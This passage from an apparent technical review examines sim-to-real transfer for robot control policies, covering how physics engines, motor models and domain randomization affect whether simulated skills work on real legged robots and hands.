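With the arm low, the robot in Isaac Gym kept twisting rapidly from side to side. Its turning error was 0.30 radians per second, or about 17 degrees per second, even when it was commanded to stand still. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt forces of rigid contact, which destabilized the robot when the lowered arm shifted its weight. In MuJoCo the robot moved smoothly in all three arm positions, but its feet slid along the floor while it stood.

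Raising MuJoCo's impratio setting to 100, which makes contacts resist sideways creep more strongly, nearly eliminated the sliding. The errors while standing fell to 0.00. But the averages over all movements barely changed, and the forward error with the arm low rose slightly. A team that looked only at average speed errors would have missed the most visible difference between the two MuJoCo settings.

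Liu and colleagues call the grip at the higher setting unrealistic and warn against taking the lower errors as a sign of a robust policy. Their warning is sensible, but the grip may be more realistic than they suggest, because the setting only reduces the creep that soft contacts add. The sliding at the default setting is more likely to be the artefact.

In nearly every arm position, this policy followed its commands at least as well in MuJoCo as in the engine where it trained, and with the arm low its turning error was about half as large in MuJoCo. The simplest version of the imprint view would predict better performance in the training engine. Perhaps MuJoCo's softer contacts absorbed jolts that the policy had never learned to control. Performing well in a second engine doesn't show that this engine is more realistic.

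On the real robot, the policy was steadiest with the arm in the middle. With the arm high, the body shook, which Liu and colleagues compare to the oscillations in Isaac Gym. With the arm low, the robot walked more slowly and less fluidly, but it stayed stable without persistent oscillation. Isaac Gym had produced the oscillation in the wrong arm position, and MuJoCo hadn't produced it at all. The team gives no speed errors for the real robot, so we can't tell which engine was closer overall. The simulations also differed in more than contact, since the team had to rebuild the robot's model for MuJoCo.

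#### A robot with one-gram legs

Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, used sim-to-sim transfer to catch a fault before it reached the hardware. Their quadruped weighs 270 grams, and each lower leg about 1 gram. They ran the same policy in several engines with the same motor parameters, and the policy failed completely in the Isaac Gym mode where the controller commands torque directly.

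The problem was how Isaac Gym applied the torque. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, it held the commanded torque constant over several solver iterations, which affected the contact calculation differently from MuJoCo's single update every millisecond. A given torque changes the speed of a light leg much more than that of a heavy one, so a detail that would hardly affect an ordinary quadruped made this one fail. The team switched to a mode in which the policy commands joint positions and the engine computes the torques.

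A policy can fail in a second engine just because someone has listed the joints in a different order or reversed the sign of an angle, which is a common source of false alarms. To rule this out, the team fed the same recorded motion through the code that prepares the policy's inputs for each engine. The results matched to the limit of numerical precision, so the remaining difference had to come from the simulation.

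The final policy walked on the real robot, but it still tracked speed imprecisely after the comparison between engines had helped the team remove a serious fault. At the commanded speed of 0.15 metres per second, its forward speed error was 0.037 metres per second (about 25 percent) upright and 0.050 (about 33 percent) upside down.

#### Picking up mugs

In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026) used PhysX to train a policy that controls a robot arm to pick up mugs by the handle. In PhysX, the policy succeeded with 93 percent of upright mugs and 94 percent of inverted ones. In Newton, it succeeded in 85 to 90 percent of attempts, depending on the mug's pose and how much the team varied the arm's starting height.

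This is a good result, but the test in Newton included three aids. The team simplified the shapes of the finger pads and the handle to make contact more stable. The program counted a grasp only after both fingers had touched the handle. It then performed a standard lift itself, so the policy no longer controlled the arm when a weak grip would usually fail.

The results therefore mainly concern the approach to the handle and the decision to close the fingers, which depend more on geometry than on friction. Qiu and colleagues describe the test similarly and say that the lift was standardized. Mugs almost never tipped over, and almost all the failures in Newton were empty grasps, in which the fingers closed without a stable hold on the handle.

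The real arm succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts each with upright and inverted mugs. With only ten attempts per orientation, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 94 percent. That range includes every result in Newton and the PhysX result for upright mugs, so we can't tell from the real trials which engine predicted the robot's performance better.

None of these three teams reports training a second policy in the other engine. If each policy worked best in the engine it was trained in, that would be strong evidence of an imprint. Running both policies on the same real robot would then show how much the imprint affected real-world performance.

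### When the choice of engine shows

The choice of engine matters least when contacts don't slip. A foot that stays in place acts as a fixed point, so the force on it is mostly whatever the robot's motion requires, and engines compute that motion with the same mechanics. Once the foot slides, the friction law determines the force, and engines approximate that law differently. This explains why Solo-12 behaved similarly across engines on a floor with good grip and why Cassie's landings provided almost no information about friction.

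Creep is an exception because it affects feet that should be sticking. It is easy to miss while a robot walks, since each foot soon leaves the ground, but it adds up when the robot stands still. Testing only walking can therefore make two engines look more alike than they are.

The duration of contact also matters, because a policy needs time to correct errors. The mug policy issued 12 commands per second, or one every 83 milliseconds, while the measured part of Cassie's landing lasted 50 milliseconds. A policy with that command rate could issue at most one command during such an impact, so any error in the simulated impact would pass almost unchanged into the robot's motion. Over several seconds of walking, the same policy would have dozens of chances to correct a small error.

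When parts are very light and time steps are long, numerical choices noticeably affect the results, even between engines with similar contact equations. Simulations of the cube recordings used a time step of about 0.7 milliseconds, and a shorter one didn't improve the predictions. The mug policy trained with a step of 8.3 milliseconds, about twelve times as long. An engine may therefore be more accurate in a careful test than in the training runs that use it.

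### Why agreement between engines is not enough

Suppose a policy's speed is A in one engine, B in another and R on the real robot. The engines' errors are A − R and B − R. Subtracting one from the other gives

(A − R) − (B − R) = A − B

Sim-to-sim transfer measures only the difference between the two engines' errors, because the real value, R, cancels out. An error that both engines share therefore doesn't appear in the comparison. If both simulated robots walk at 1.0 metre per second and the real one walks at 0.7, the comparison shows no difference, although both engines are wrong by 0.3 metres per second.

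Tests against real recordings have found errors that engines share. Acosta and colleagues found several cube tosses that Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet all predicted badly, often ones in which an edge or corner struck the table with friction. Drake and MuJoCo also exaggerated the twist when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet. Similarly, two engines that treat a cardboard box as rigid would both leave out the dents.

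Physics engines are likely to share errors because their developers rely on rigid bodies, a few contact points and Coulomb's law, and some copy one another's settings. SONIC-K1's nearly equal success in Isaac Lab and MuJoCo is evidence that it doesn't depend on a quirk of one engine, but it could still depend on an assumption that both make.

Engines can also agree because of the policy being tested. A robot with a cautious gait whose feet never slip will behave much the same in engines with very different friction laws, so its success in both doesn't show whether either law is right.

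Disagreement between engines is more informative than agreement. If a policy walks in one engine and falls in another, and the robot model and code match, at least one simulation must be wrong about something that affects that policy. The comparison doesn't identify which one, so a team that rejected every policy that failed in a second engine would sometimes discard one that works on the real robot. Still, checking takes little effort and can prevent damage to hardware, as it may have done for the 270-gram quadruped. Only a measurement on the real robot can reveal an error that every available engine shares. The B1, for example, shook with its arm raised, although its turning error in that position had been low in both simulators.

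## How models of motors enter the learned skill

A physics engine needs the torque at every joint before it can compute how a robot moves, but most walking policies don't command torque directly. They issue a target angle for each joint, often 50 to 200 times per second, and a controller turns the target into a torque. The usual formula is

τ = kp · (target − angle) − kd · velocity

The position gain kp sets how strongly the motor pulls toward the target, and the damping gain kd sets how strongly it resists movement. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used a kp of 50 newton-metres per radian and a kd of 0.1 for the quadruped ANYmal. With these gains, a motionless joint 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its target receives 10 newton-metres of torque.

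A foot on the ground can't reach a target below the surface, so such a target makes the leg push. Hwangbo and colleagues observe that their policies learn to account for these position errors and use them to generate force. The gains therefore help determine how much force each command produces. ANYmal performed about the same with a kp of 80, so it tolerated some change in the gains.

### What the formula leaves out

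The simplest motor model applies the formula's torque at once and in full. Real joints depart from it in several ways.

Sensor readings and commands take time to travel. If a joint turns at 10 radians per second and the controller works from a reading 10 milliseconds old, that reading is off by 0.1 radians. With ANYmal's gain, this error makes the torque wrong by 5 newton-metres.

Motors also weaken as they speed up, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. For an ideal direct-current motor at full voltage,

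τ = K · (V − Kω) / R

where V is the battery voltage, ω is the motor's speed, R is its electrical resistance and K is a constant of the motor. The torque falls to zero at a speed of V/K. Suppose a battery drops from 16.8 to 14.0 volts, a loss of one sixth. At 80 percent of the top speed the motor had on the full battery, it now has only one sixth of the torque it had before. A slow walk might never reveal the difference.

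Gears add backlash and friction, which uses up some of the torque. They also magnify the inertia of the rotor, the spinning part of the motor. This magnified inertia is called the armature, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, compute it for a humanoid as

armature = N² · J

where J is the rotor's own inertia and N is the gear ratio. The ratio counts twice because the rotor spins N times as fast as the joint and the gears multiply its resistance by N again. With a ratio of 10, a rotor inertia of 0.00005 kg·m² becomes 0.005 at the joint, as much as a 125-gram weight mounted 20 centimetres from the axis.

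### Minitaur and simulated delay

In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues showed how much these details matter. They used Bullet to train Minitaur, a small quadruped whose eight motors drive its legs without gears. Bullet's built-in position control treated the target as a constraint to satisfy by the end of each time step, rather than using the formula above. This kept simulated motors stable at gains that made real ones oscillate.

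With this default motor model and no delay, the policies learned a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. Tan and colleagues suspected that the default model damped movement too heavily. They replaced it with the formula for an ideal motor, but the real Minitaur still often sank or couldn't lift its feet under controllers that worked in simulation. At high current, a real motor's torque stops growing in proportion to the current, so they added a correction.

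The researchers measured delay by sending the motor a pulse one time step long and timing how soon the sensors reported movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the motor controller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the separate computer that ran the policy. They included both delays in the simulation.

Training with the same reward now usually produced a gallop, which reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the real robot. The motor model affected both which gait the robot learned and whether that gait transferred.

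To separate the causes, the team trained controllers for trotting under three conditions: the original simulation, the original simulation with random pushes, and the improved simulation with random pushes. They trained 100 controllers for each condition, took the three with the highest simulated return and ran each three times on the robot. All the chosen controllers did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulation did about as well on the robot. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay also produced controllers that failed on the robot.

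Each condition had only nine runs, but the failures were large. Training against random pushes, which should make a policy more tolerant of errors in general, didn't make up for a bad motor model.

### ANYmal and the actuator network

Minitaur's motors were unusually easy to describe, whereas each of ANYmal's 12 joints has an electric motor, a high-ratio gearbox and a spring. A target angle becomes a desired torque, then a desired current, then a voltage. The motor turns the gears, the gears stretch the spring, and the spring moves the joint. An earlier hand-written model of this chain had nearly a hundred parameters, many of which nobody could measure accurately.

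Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the equations with a small neural network, which they called an actuator network. It estimates a joint's torque from the joint's position error and velocity at the present moment, 10 milliseconds ago and 20 milliseconds ago. The rest of the simulation remained conventional, with rigid links and hard contacts that obeyed Coulomb's law of friction.

To collect data, the researchers moved the robot's feet along sine waves of 5 to 10 centimetres at 1 to 25 cycles per second. The feet repeatedly touched and left the ground, and people disturbed the robot by hand. Recording 12 joints at 400 samples per second gave more than a million samples in less than four minutes.

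On recordings held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor model, which assumes the motor delivers the commanded torque instantly. On movements that the trained policies later produced, the network's error was 0.97 and the ideal model's was 5.74.

The team then trained policies by the same procedure with three motor models: the network, the ideal motor and a detailed hand-written model. The hand-written model included the drive's actual control software, and the team had spent more than a week tuning it. When the real ANYmal ran the policies trained with the ideal and hand-written models, its legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. With the policy trained on the network, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure while people pushed it.

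This is strong evidence that the motor model mattered, because the procedure was otherwise identical. On a floor with good grip, by contrast, the choice of contact model had hardly changed the speed of the simulated quadruped Solo-12. The two experiments used different robots and controllers, but they suggest that a bad motor model may do more harm than an approximate friction law in ordinary walking.

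A separate policy for fast running reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, beating the previous record of 1.2. It used the full 40 newton-metres of torque and the full joint speed of 12 radians per second. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested, but only after the team relaxed a limit on joint speed.

It is fair to call the hand-written physics of these motors inadequate, but four minutes of measurement corrected it, and the walking policy then trained for nine days of simulated time. The policies kept working for more than three months as the robot wore down and the team changed its equipment, including one new drive with a spring three times as stiff. This suggests that the skill did not depend narrowly on the measured motors.

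### What a learned motor model takes from its designers

A network trained on measurements still reflects decisions about what to measure. ANYmal's network doesn't receive the battery voltage or the motor's temperature, so it can't represent a motor that weakens as the battery drains. The network also predicts each joint's torque from that joint's history alone. Hwangbo and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail for hydraulic joints that share a pressure reservoir. Electric joints that share a battery also affect each other, though more weakly.

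The test motions matter as well, and designers have to choose them by guessing how the robot will move before it has learned to. When the recordings covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally during training. Even with a wide range, the network's error was about 30 percent higher on the trained policies' movements than on the held-back recordings.

The method also requires a robot that can measure its joint torques. ANYmal does this by measuring how far the springs in its joints stretch, but many robots have no torque sensors.

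Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), from the same laboratory as the ANYmal network, returned to written equations in *Towards bridging the gap* and fitted the parameters to the robot. They hung the robot in the air and swung its legs for 20 to 60 seconds at a gradually rising frequency. They then replayed the same commands in 4,096 simulations at once and searched for the parameter values that best reproduced the recorded joint angles. Each joint has four parameters: armature, damping, friction and an offset in its angle sensor. One delay applies to the whole robot, so a robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters. The method needs no torque measurements.

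Bjelonic and colleagues excluded contact from their recordings, whereas Hwangbo and colleagues deliberately included it. Contact makes the recording resemble walking, but it adds outside forces that the team can't measure, and the body's weight hides the motors' behaviour.

Recordings of joint angles also leave one question open, which the designers have to settle themselves. Leaving friction and torque limits aside, a joint in the air obeys

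I · acceleration + d · velocity = kp · (target − angle) − kd · velocity

where I is its inertia and d its damping. If I, d, kp and kd all double, both sides double and the joint moves exactly as before. The two versions would differ only when the leg met resistance, where the one with doubled gains would push twice as hard. No recording of free motion can tell them apart, so Bjelonic and colleagues take the gains as known and fit the rest.

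The team reports reliable transfer to three main robots and ten others without randomizing the fitted dynamics parameters, although training still varied the floor's friction and included pushes. This supports the view that a few measured numbers can capture most of what matters about a motor. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) object that actuator networks tend to mix several physical effects in a black box, and that fitting a whole robot at once can confuse the motors with the rest of its dynamics. Other researchers learn corrections to the entire simulation, not only its motors.

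### Motor limits at sprinting speed

Tao and colleagues modelled the limits of the motor instead. Their quadruped, BlackPanther2, weighs 36.5 kilograms and sprints close to what its motors can deliver. Current in a spinning motor induces a voltage of its own, which uses up part of the supply. If v_q is the part of the voltage that serves to produce torque and v_d is the induced part, then

v_d² + v_q² ≤ V_max²

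Simpler models set v_d to zero. This matters little at low speed, but v_d grows with both speed and torque. When v_d reaches 60 percent of the voltage limit, only 80 percent remains for v_q. A simulation that ignores v_d therefore overestimates the torque available when the robot runs fast.

The team trained policies with different motor limits in Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo under realistic limits. The policy trained with the same maximum torque at every permitted speed reached 11.0 metres per second. The one trained with a conventional motor model reached 11.7, and the one trained with the refined model, which simulated the weakest motors, reached 12.4. The two slower policies had learned strides that required more torque than the realistic limits allowed, so the robot lost power and pitched back and forth.

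This is a measured case of training that exploits an engine's error. However, Tao and colleagues made the comparison only in simulation, under limits they considered realistic, so it may favor their own model. Their outdoor result is better evidence. The real robot ran 100 metres on concrete in 11.67 seconds and reached 11.65 metres per second, 6 percent below its simulated top speed.

Slower robots can manage with cruder limits. Chen and colleagues measured how torque falls with speed in the motors of the Booster T1, a humanoid. They set fixed limits at the torque and speed where each curve bends downward, such as 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second for the knee. These limits give up some of the motor's top speed, but they keep the simulated motor from producing full torque at speeds where the real one has begun to weaken. The real T1 ran at up to 2 metres per second. A torque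 limit that's safe at one speed can be wrong at another, which may also be why the Go2 in *PROOF* leapt better with a lower limit.

### A default of zero

Rotor inertia is easier to forget, because a simulation can run without it. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a Xiaomi Cyberdog 2, a small quadruped, to stand and step on its hind legs in Isaac Gym. The simulator sets armature, the parameter for rotor inertia, to zero by default, so the simulated rotors had no inertia. When the team moved the policies to MuJoCo, they found that zero armature caused failure there.

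The policies had trained with zero armature, but they ran without failing in MuJoCo with armature values of 0.002 and 0.005 kg·m². They held their position about as well as in Isaac Gym, but their mean squared error in turning speed was two to three times as large. The armature may not explain the larger error, because the engines also treat contact differently. D'Elia and colleagues didn't test a real robot.

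They don't explain the failure at zero, but a likely cause is numerical. Suppose an engine computes the damping torque from the velocity at the start of a time step of length h. For a joint with inertia I on which only damping acts,

v_new = (1 − h · kd / I) · v

With a 5-millisecond step, a kd of 0.5 and a very light part with an inertia of 0.0005, each step multiplies the joint's velocity by −4, so the joint reverses direction and moves four times as fast. Adding an armature of 0.005 changes the factor to about 0.55, and the joint slows down as it should.

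*FRoM-W1* (2026), a paper on humanoids that follow instructions in everyday language, reports rapid oscillations in light joints such as wrists and heads, and attributes them to the physics engine's limited numerical accuracy. It recommends freezing those joints during training and controlling them separately on the real robot. A robot trained this way does not learn to use those joints because of the engine's numerical limits.

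Setting armature to its real value makes a simulation both more accurate and more stable than leaving it at zero. But an engineer who raises it above the real value to stabilize a simulation also changes the task. In *When Robots Outweigh Objects* (2026), policies that learned manipulation by imitating demonstrations became less reliable when only the reflected inertia of an arm or a hand increased. Whether this also affects transfer to real robots is still unknown.

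### A hand without torque sensors

Robot hands pose a different problem because they have to control their force when holding something fragile. In *Closing the Reality Gap*, ByteDance Seed (2025) names motor dynamics as one of four main gaps between simulated and real hands, along with perception, contact and situations absent from training. The team used a five-fingered hand with 12 motors that report electric current but not torque.

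The policies take torque readings as input because the simulator supplies them. To find a substitute, the researchers applied a range of forces to the fingertips in simulation and on the real hand. Contact force rose in proportion to torque in simulation and in proportion to current on the real hand. The researchers divided each signal by its maximum to put both on a scale from 0 to 1, then gave the policy on the real hand the scaled current in place of the scaled torque.

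This matches proportions of the maximum force rather than the forces themselves. If the strongest simulated press were 20 newtons and the strongest real one 16, a reading of 0.5 would mean 10 newtons in training and 8 on the real hand. The team also calibrated the fingers while they were nearly still, and friction in the gears may be different when the fingers move fast.

The researchers also added motor imperfections to the simulation, which change how the motors respond to the commands sent to them. Torque drops to zero when a joint is very close to its target, which imitates play in the gears. Maximum torque falls linearly as speed rises, and another factor represents losses in the drive. Training randomizes these values for each motor at the start of every episode.

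On the real hand, the best policy turned a cube by 90 degrees an average of 25 times in a row over ten trials, with a range from 8 to 55. The team also tested removing touch signals and parts of the reward. Without any touch information, the average fell to 1.1, so touch was indispensable. The team considers motor dynamics the most critical gap of all, but they never removed the motor model, so its contribution remains unknown.

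### When realism hinders learning

More realistic motor models can also make a skill harder to discover. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, based on work with Apollo, a large humanoid made by Apptronik. A policy explores by adding random changes to its target angles. On a light robot, these changes make the feet stutter, and the stutter soon develops into steps. A heavy robot needs high gains to hold itself up, so the same random changes demand more torque than its motors can produce.

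The paper supports this with a scaling argument. If a robot grows by a factor of c in every dimension, its mass and motor torque grow by c³, but the gain it needs grows with mass times leg length, or c⁴. With a gain of 50, ANYmal's motors reach their limit of 40 newton-metres at a position error of 0.8 radians. A robot twice the size would need 16 times the gain but have only 8 times the torque, so its motors would reach their limit at 0.4 radians. Engineers can lower the gains to make learning easier, but then the policy transfers badly.

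Morgenstein and colleagues divide the training between two simulations. In Isaac Lab, they train a policy on a simplified model of the Apollo robot with low gains, no joint friction, no delay and no limits on torque or joint speed. They also replace the closed linkages that drive some of its joints with simple hinges. Alongside the policy, they train a network to predict the robot's next pose. In MuJoCo, they then train a new policy on a detailed model that they have checked against the hardware and that uses the real robot's high gains. They reward this policy for following the predicted poses, but it must learn its own torques. It then runs on the real Apollo without further training.

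The simplifications thus influence how the robot moves without determining the forces it uses. If the simplified Apollo learned a stride that needed impossible torque, the second policy could only approximate it under realistic limits. That makes unlimited motors less dangerous here than in the sprinting experiment, where the policy went straight from generous limits to strict ones.

The method requires a second round of training, and engineers must still build an accurate simulation. Morgenstein and colleagues also warn that motor parameters identified for one engine may not carry over exactly to another, which suggests that some fitted values compensate for the engine as well as describe the motor. Their position paper includes only one case study. It gives no success rates and doesn't compare the resulting policy with one trained in the detailed simulation from the start, so it shows that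 the method can work on a large humanoid but not how much it helps.

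## Who decides what the robot must be robust to

Domain randomization replaces an engineer's single guess at a property's value with a range of values, but someone still has to choose the range and which properties get one.

### Too little noise and too much

Researchers at the University of Sussex met this problem in the 1990s, when they evolved controllers for small robots in simulation. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) reports experiments with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. The two tasks were to drive around without hitting obstacles and to reach a lamp.

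The team measured the random variation in the real robot's sensors and motors. They then evolved neural networks in simulations with no noise, the measured amount, or twice that amount. They ran the evolution five times for each task and noise level, loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera, and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulation | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
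|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are the researchers' own judgments, and each averages only five controllers, so the individual failures are more informative. One controller that evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees, so in simulation it kept circling the room and earned a high score. The real Khepera's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this circuit and ran into things, because its network did not respond to obstacles on one side.

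A controller that evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. It used one light sensor on each side, and when the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings were slightly too weak to drive the wheels. In simulation, noise kept pushing the readings up, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were too steady for that, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

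Engineers add noise to stop a controller from relying on details of the simulator, but this controller relied on the noise. The amount of noise is therefore another assumption that a search can exploit.

### Deciding what a controller may use

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded from such failures that conditions should change between trials as well as within them. A controller can come to rely on noise that is always present. If some trials are noisy and others are quiet, only a controller that copes with both will do well in every trial.

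Jakobi combined this rule with a division of the simulation into two parts. The designer first decides which interactions between the robot and its surroundings the task requires, and calls these the base set. The simulation includes a model of them, which varies slightly from trial to trial so that controllers learn to tolerate its errors. Everything else is there only because the program needs some value, and it varies so much between trials that no controller can rely on it. A controller that still succeeds reliably must be using the base set, however crude the rest of the simulation is.

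To test the idea, Jakobi had a Khepera drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation contained no junction. When the simulated robot had gone far enough down one corridor, the program moved it to the middle of another, facing the wall. The infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so almost everywhere in a T-maze they detect the same thing as in a plain corridor. The readings differ only behind the robot after the move, where the real maze has an opening and the simulation had a solid wall. Jakobi made the readings there high in some trials, low in others, and random in the rest.

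The simulation consisted of about 300 lines of code and two tables of numbers, and it ignored momentum. In 60 trials with the real robot, the evolved controller took the correct turn every time. Some of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors had all been between 13 and 23 centimetres wide.

*Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) extended the method to a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. Jakobi left out cases where the legs collide or the belly drags on the floor, which are hard to predict, and modelled only a robot that was already walking properly. In the simulation, the speed of each side of the robot was the sum of its four legs' motions, with low legs counting more than high ones. Even a leg in the air therefore helped to move the body, which is false. But the fastest way to walk under this rule was to lift every leg that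 was swinging the wrong way as high as possible, and a real robot should do the same. Jakobi reports that the behaviour transferred perfectly.

The eight-legged robot complicates both sides of the debate. Its controllers worked in the real world after training on physics that was plainly wrong, so they can't have needed accurate equations. But the false rule was useful only because Jakobi knew beforehand what good walking looks like. Jakobi writes that the method forces a controller to use the interactions "picked out by the simulation designer". The 1997 paper also acknowledges that evolution in such a simulation, unlike evolution in the real world, can't make use of features that nobody had thought of. Levine later made much the same argument about the designer's foresight. The designer also has to limit the variation, because with too much of it no reliable controller evolves at all.

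### What averaging over a range rewards

In its modern form, domain randomization changes the quantity that training tries to raise. Let ξ be the list of simulator parameters that vary, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and let J(π, ξ) be the return of policy π in a simulation with those values. Training then maximizes

J_p(π) = E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

where p is a probability distribution that the engineer chooses. Values outside the range of p have no weight, so a policy can fail completely there at no cost. Values that p makes rare have little weight.

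Braking shows what this choice does. A robot that slides to a stop from speed v on a floor with friction coefficient μ travels

d = v² / (2μg)

A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 6.4 centimetres to stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.8, and 25.5 centimetres if it is 0.2. If the robot has to stop before a flight of stairs and can't sense how slippery the floor is, it must start braking 25.5 centimetres before the edge to be safe across that whole range. On the floor with the best grip, it will then stop 19 centimetres short of the edge. If the engineer had chosen a range of 0.5 to 0.8, braking 10.2 centimetres before the edge would have been enough in every simulation, but the robot would fall down the stairs on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.2.

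Including the slippery floors doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on them either, because training maximises the average reward across all the floors. How often the robot falls therefore also depends on the penalty for falling. Suppose every friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8 is equally likely, and the robot loses 1 point for each centimetre of braking distance it allows. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, the best choice is the full 25.5 centimetres needed on the most slippery floor. If the penalty is 20 points, the best choice is about 13 centimetres, and the robot falls on 32 percent of the simulated floors.

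A simple bound shows what an engineer can promise about the real robot. For each version of the simulation, define the policy's shortfall as the return it loses compared with the best possible policy for that version alone. A shortfall is never negative. If there are M equally likely versions and the average shortfall is s, the shortfall in any single version is therefore at most

M · s

If the real robot behaves exactly like one of the versions, the bound holds for it too. Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and the average shortfall across versions is 1 point. With 10 versions, the policy loses at most 10 points on the real robot. With 100 versions, it could lose all 100, so the bound is uninformative. A wider range is more likely to include the real robot's behavior, but it loosens the bound for each version.

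The bound is useful only if the average shortfall is small. It isn't small for the robot at the stairs, because one braking distance can't suit every floor. A policy with memory could do better, because it could brake hard for a moment, detect whether the robot's feet slip, and adjust.

### A puck, a block and the use of memory

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm in MuJoCo to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, many over wide ranges. The puck's friction coefficient ran from 0.1 to 5, and each joint's damping ran from a fifth of its default value to 20 times the default. The team did little to calibrate the simulation, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

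Their best policy, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier readings and commands, succeeded in 89 percent of 28 trials on the real arm. A policy without memory succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials. When the team trained the memoryless policy without randomization, it failed in all 10 trials. Randomization was therefore essential in this experiment, and memory probably helped.

The team also trained policies with memory while leaving out one kind of variation at a time.

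| Variation left out | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 28 |
| Time between commands | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| Mass of the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
| Friction of the puck | 48% | 27 |

Timing and sensor noise mattered most. Neither is a property of the puck or the table, so an engineer who randomized only the quantities in a mechanics textbook would have missed both. The extra time between commands averaged only 1 to 8 milliseconds, depending on the episode.

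OpenAI's Dactyl project applied the method to a machine that is much harder to control. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered hand with 24 joints to turn a block to one target orientation after another. They counted how many targets the hand reached before it dropped the block, ran out of time or got to 50. Each figure below is the median of ten trials on the real hand.

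| Training simulation | Targets reached in a row |
|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 |
| No stand-ins for unmodelled effects | 2 |
| No randomization at all | 0 |

The stand-ins included a simple model of play in the motors, delayed and noisy commands, and small random forces on the block. They turned out to be as important as the physical parameters. Even with everything included, the policy performed much worse on the real robot than in simulation, where it reached a median of 50 targets. Randomization also increased the simulated practice the hand needed to reach the same level in training from about 3 years to about 100 years.

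Memory helped here as well, since a policy without it reached a median of only 3.5 targets on the real hand. After the policy with memory had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory were enough to tell in 80 percent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Training over a range of values had taught the policy to work out part of its situation, and defenders can fairly call that a skill rather than a product of one value an engineer chose.

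People chose the ranges, which were much narrower than those for the puck. The team centred many of them on values they had found by calibrating the simulation. Object size varied by 5 percent either way, masses by 50 percent, and friction coefficients by 30 percent. The team also randomized gravity, adding to each of its three components a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres per second squared. Gravity in the laboratory was known, but varying it may have been useful because a sideways pull of that size has the same effect as tilting the hand by about 2 degrees.

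The team also left touch out of the policy's inputs because they thought the hand's touch sensors would be hard to simulate. The real hand had pressure sensors in its fingertips, but their readings depended on temperature and atmospheric pressure as well as touch. Touch later proved indispensable for ByteDance Seed's hand.

Ranges can also recur across projects. *Sequential Dexterity* (2023), which chains several hand skills into longer tasks, uses the same ranges as Dactyl for masses, robot friction and object size, and the same spread for gravity. The match doesn't prove that anyone copied them. But calibration of a particular hand in 2018 is a reason to use certain numbers for that hand, not for another robot.

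### Estimating the hidden properties

Engineers can train a separate network to estimate the hidden properties and pass the estimate to the policy, instead of relying on the policy's memory. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues compared three ways of training such an estimator in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025). A robot arm had to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. In simulation, the box's mass ranged from 0.1 to 1 kilogram and its friction coefficient with the table from 0.2 to 0.8. In a harder version, the centre of mass also shifted by up to 4 centimetres.

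The team trained each kind of policy three times and tested it on the real arm with three table surfaces and four boxes with different loads. The results table gives average success on the real robot.

| What the policy receives | Centred load | Shifted load |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 69% | 32% |
| Estimate trained to match the simulator's parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Estimate trained to help predict the next motion | 78% | 48% |
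| Estimate trained to improve the policy's own results | 78% | 31% |

In simulation with shifted loads, a policy given the true parameters succeeded in 95 percent of attempts, compared with 68 percent for one without them. Yet on the real robot, an estimator of those parameters barely helped, while one that learned to predict motion helped considerably. Perhaps an engineer's list of masses and coefficients isn't the most useful description of a real box on a table.

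Three training runs are too few to settle that. One of the last method's three runs never learned the task even in simulation, which lowered the method's average. In a separate test on a simulated pendulum, the method that predicted motion was usually not the best. Iannotta and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the task. They didn't include a policy with its own memory, the approach Peng and colleagues used, so the experiment doesn't show that a separate estimator is better.

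### Ranges that widen during training

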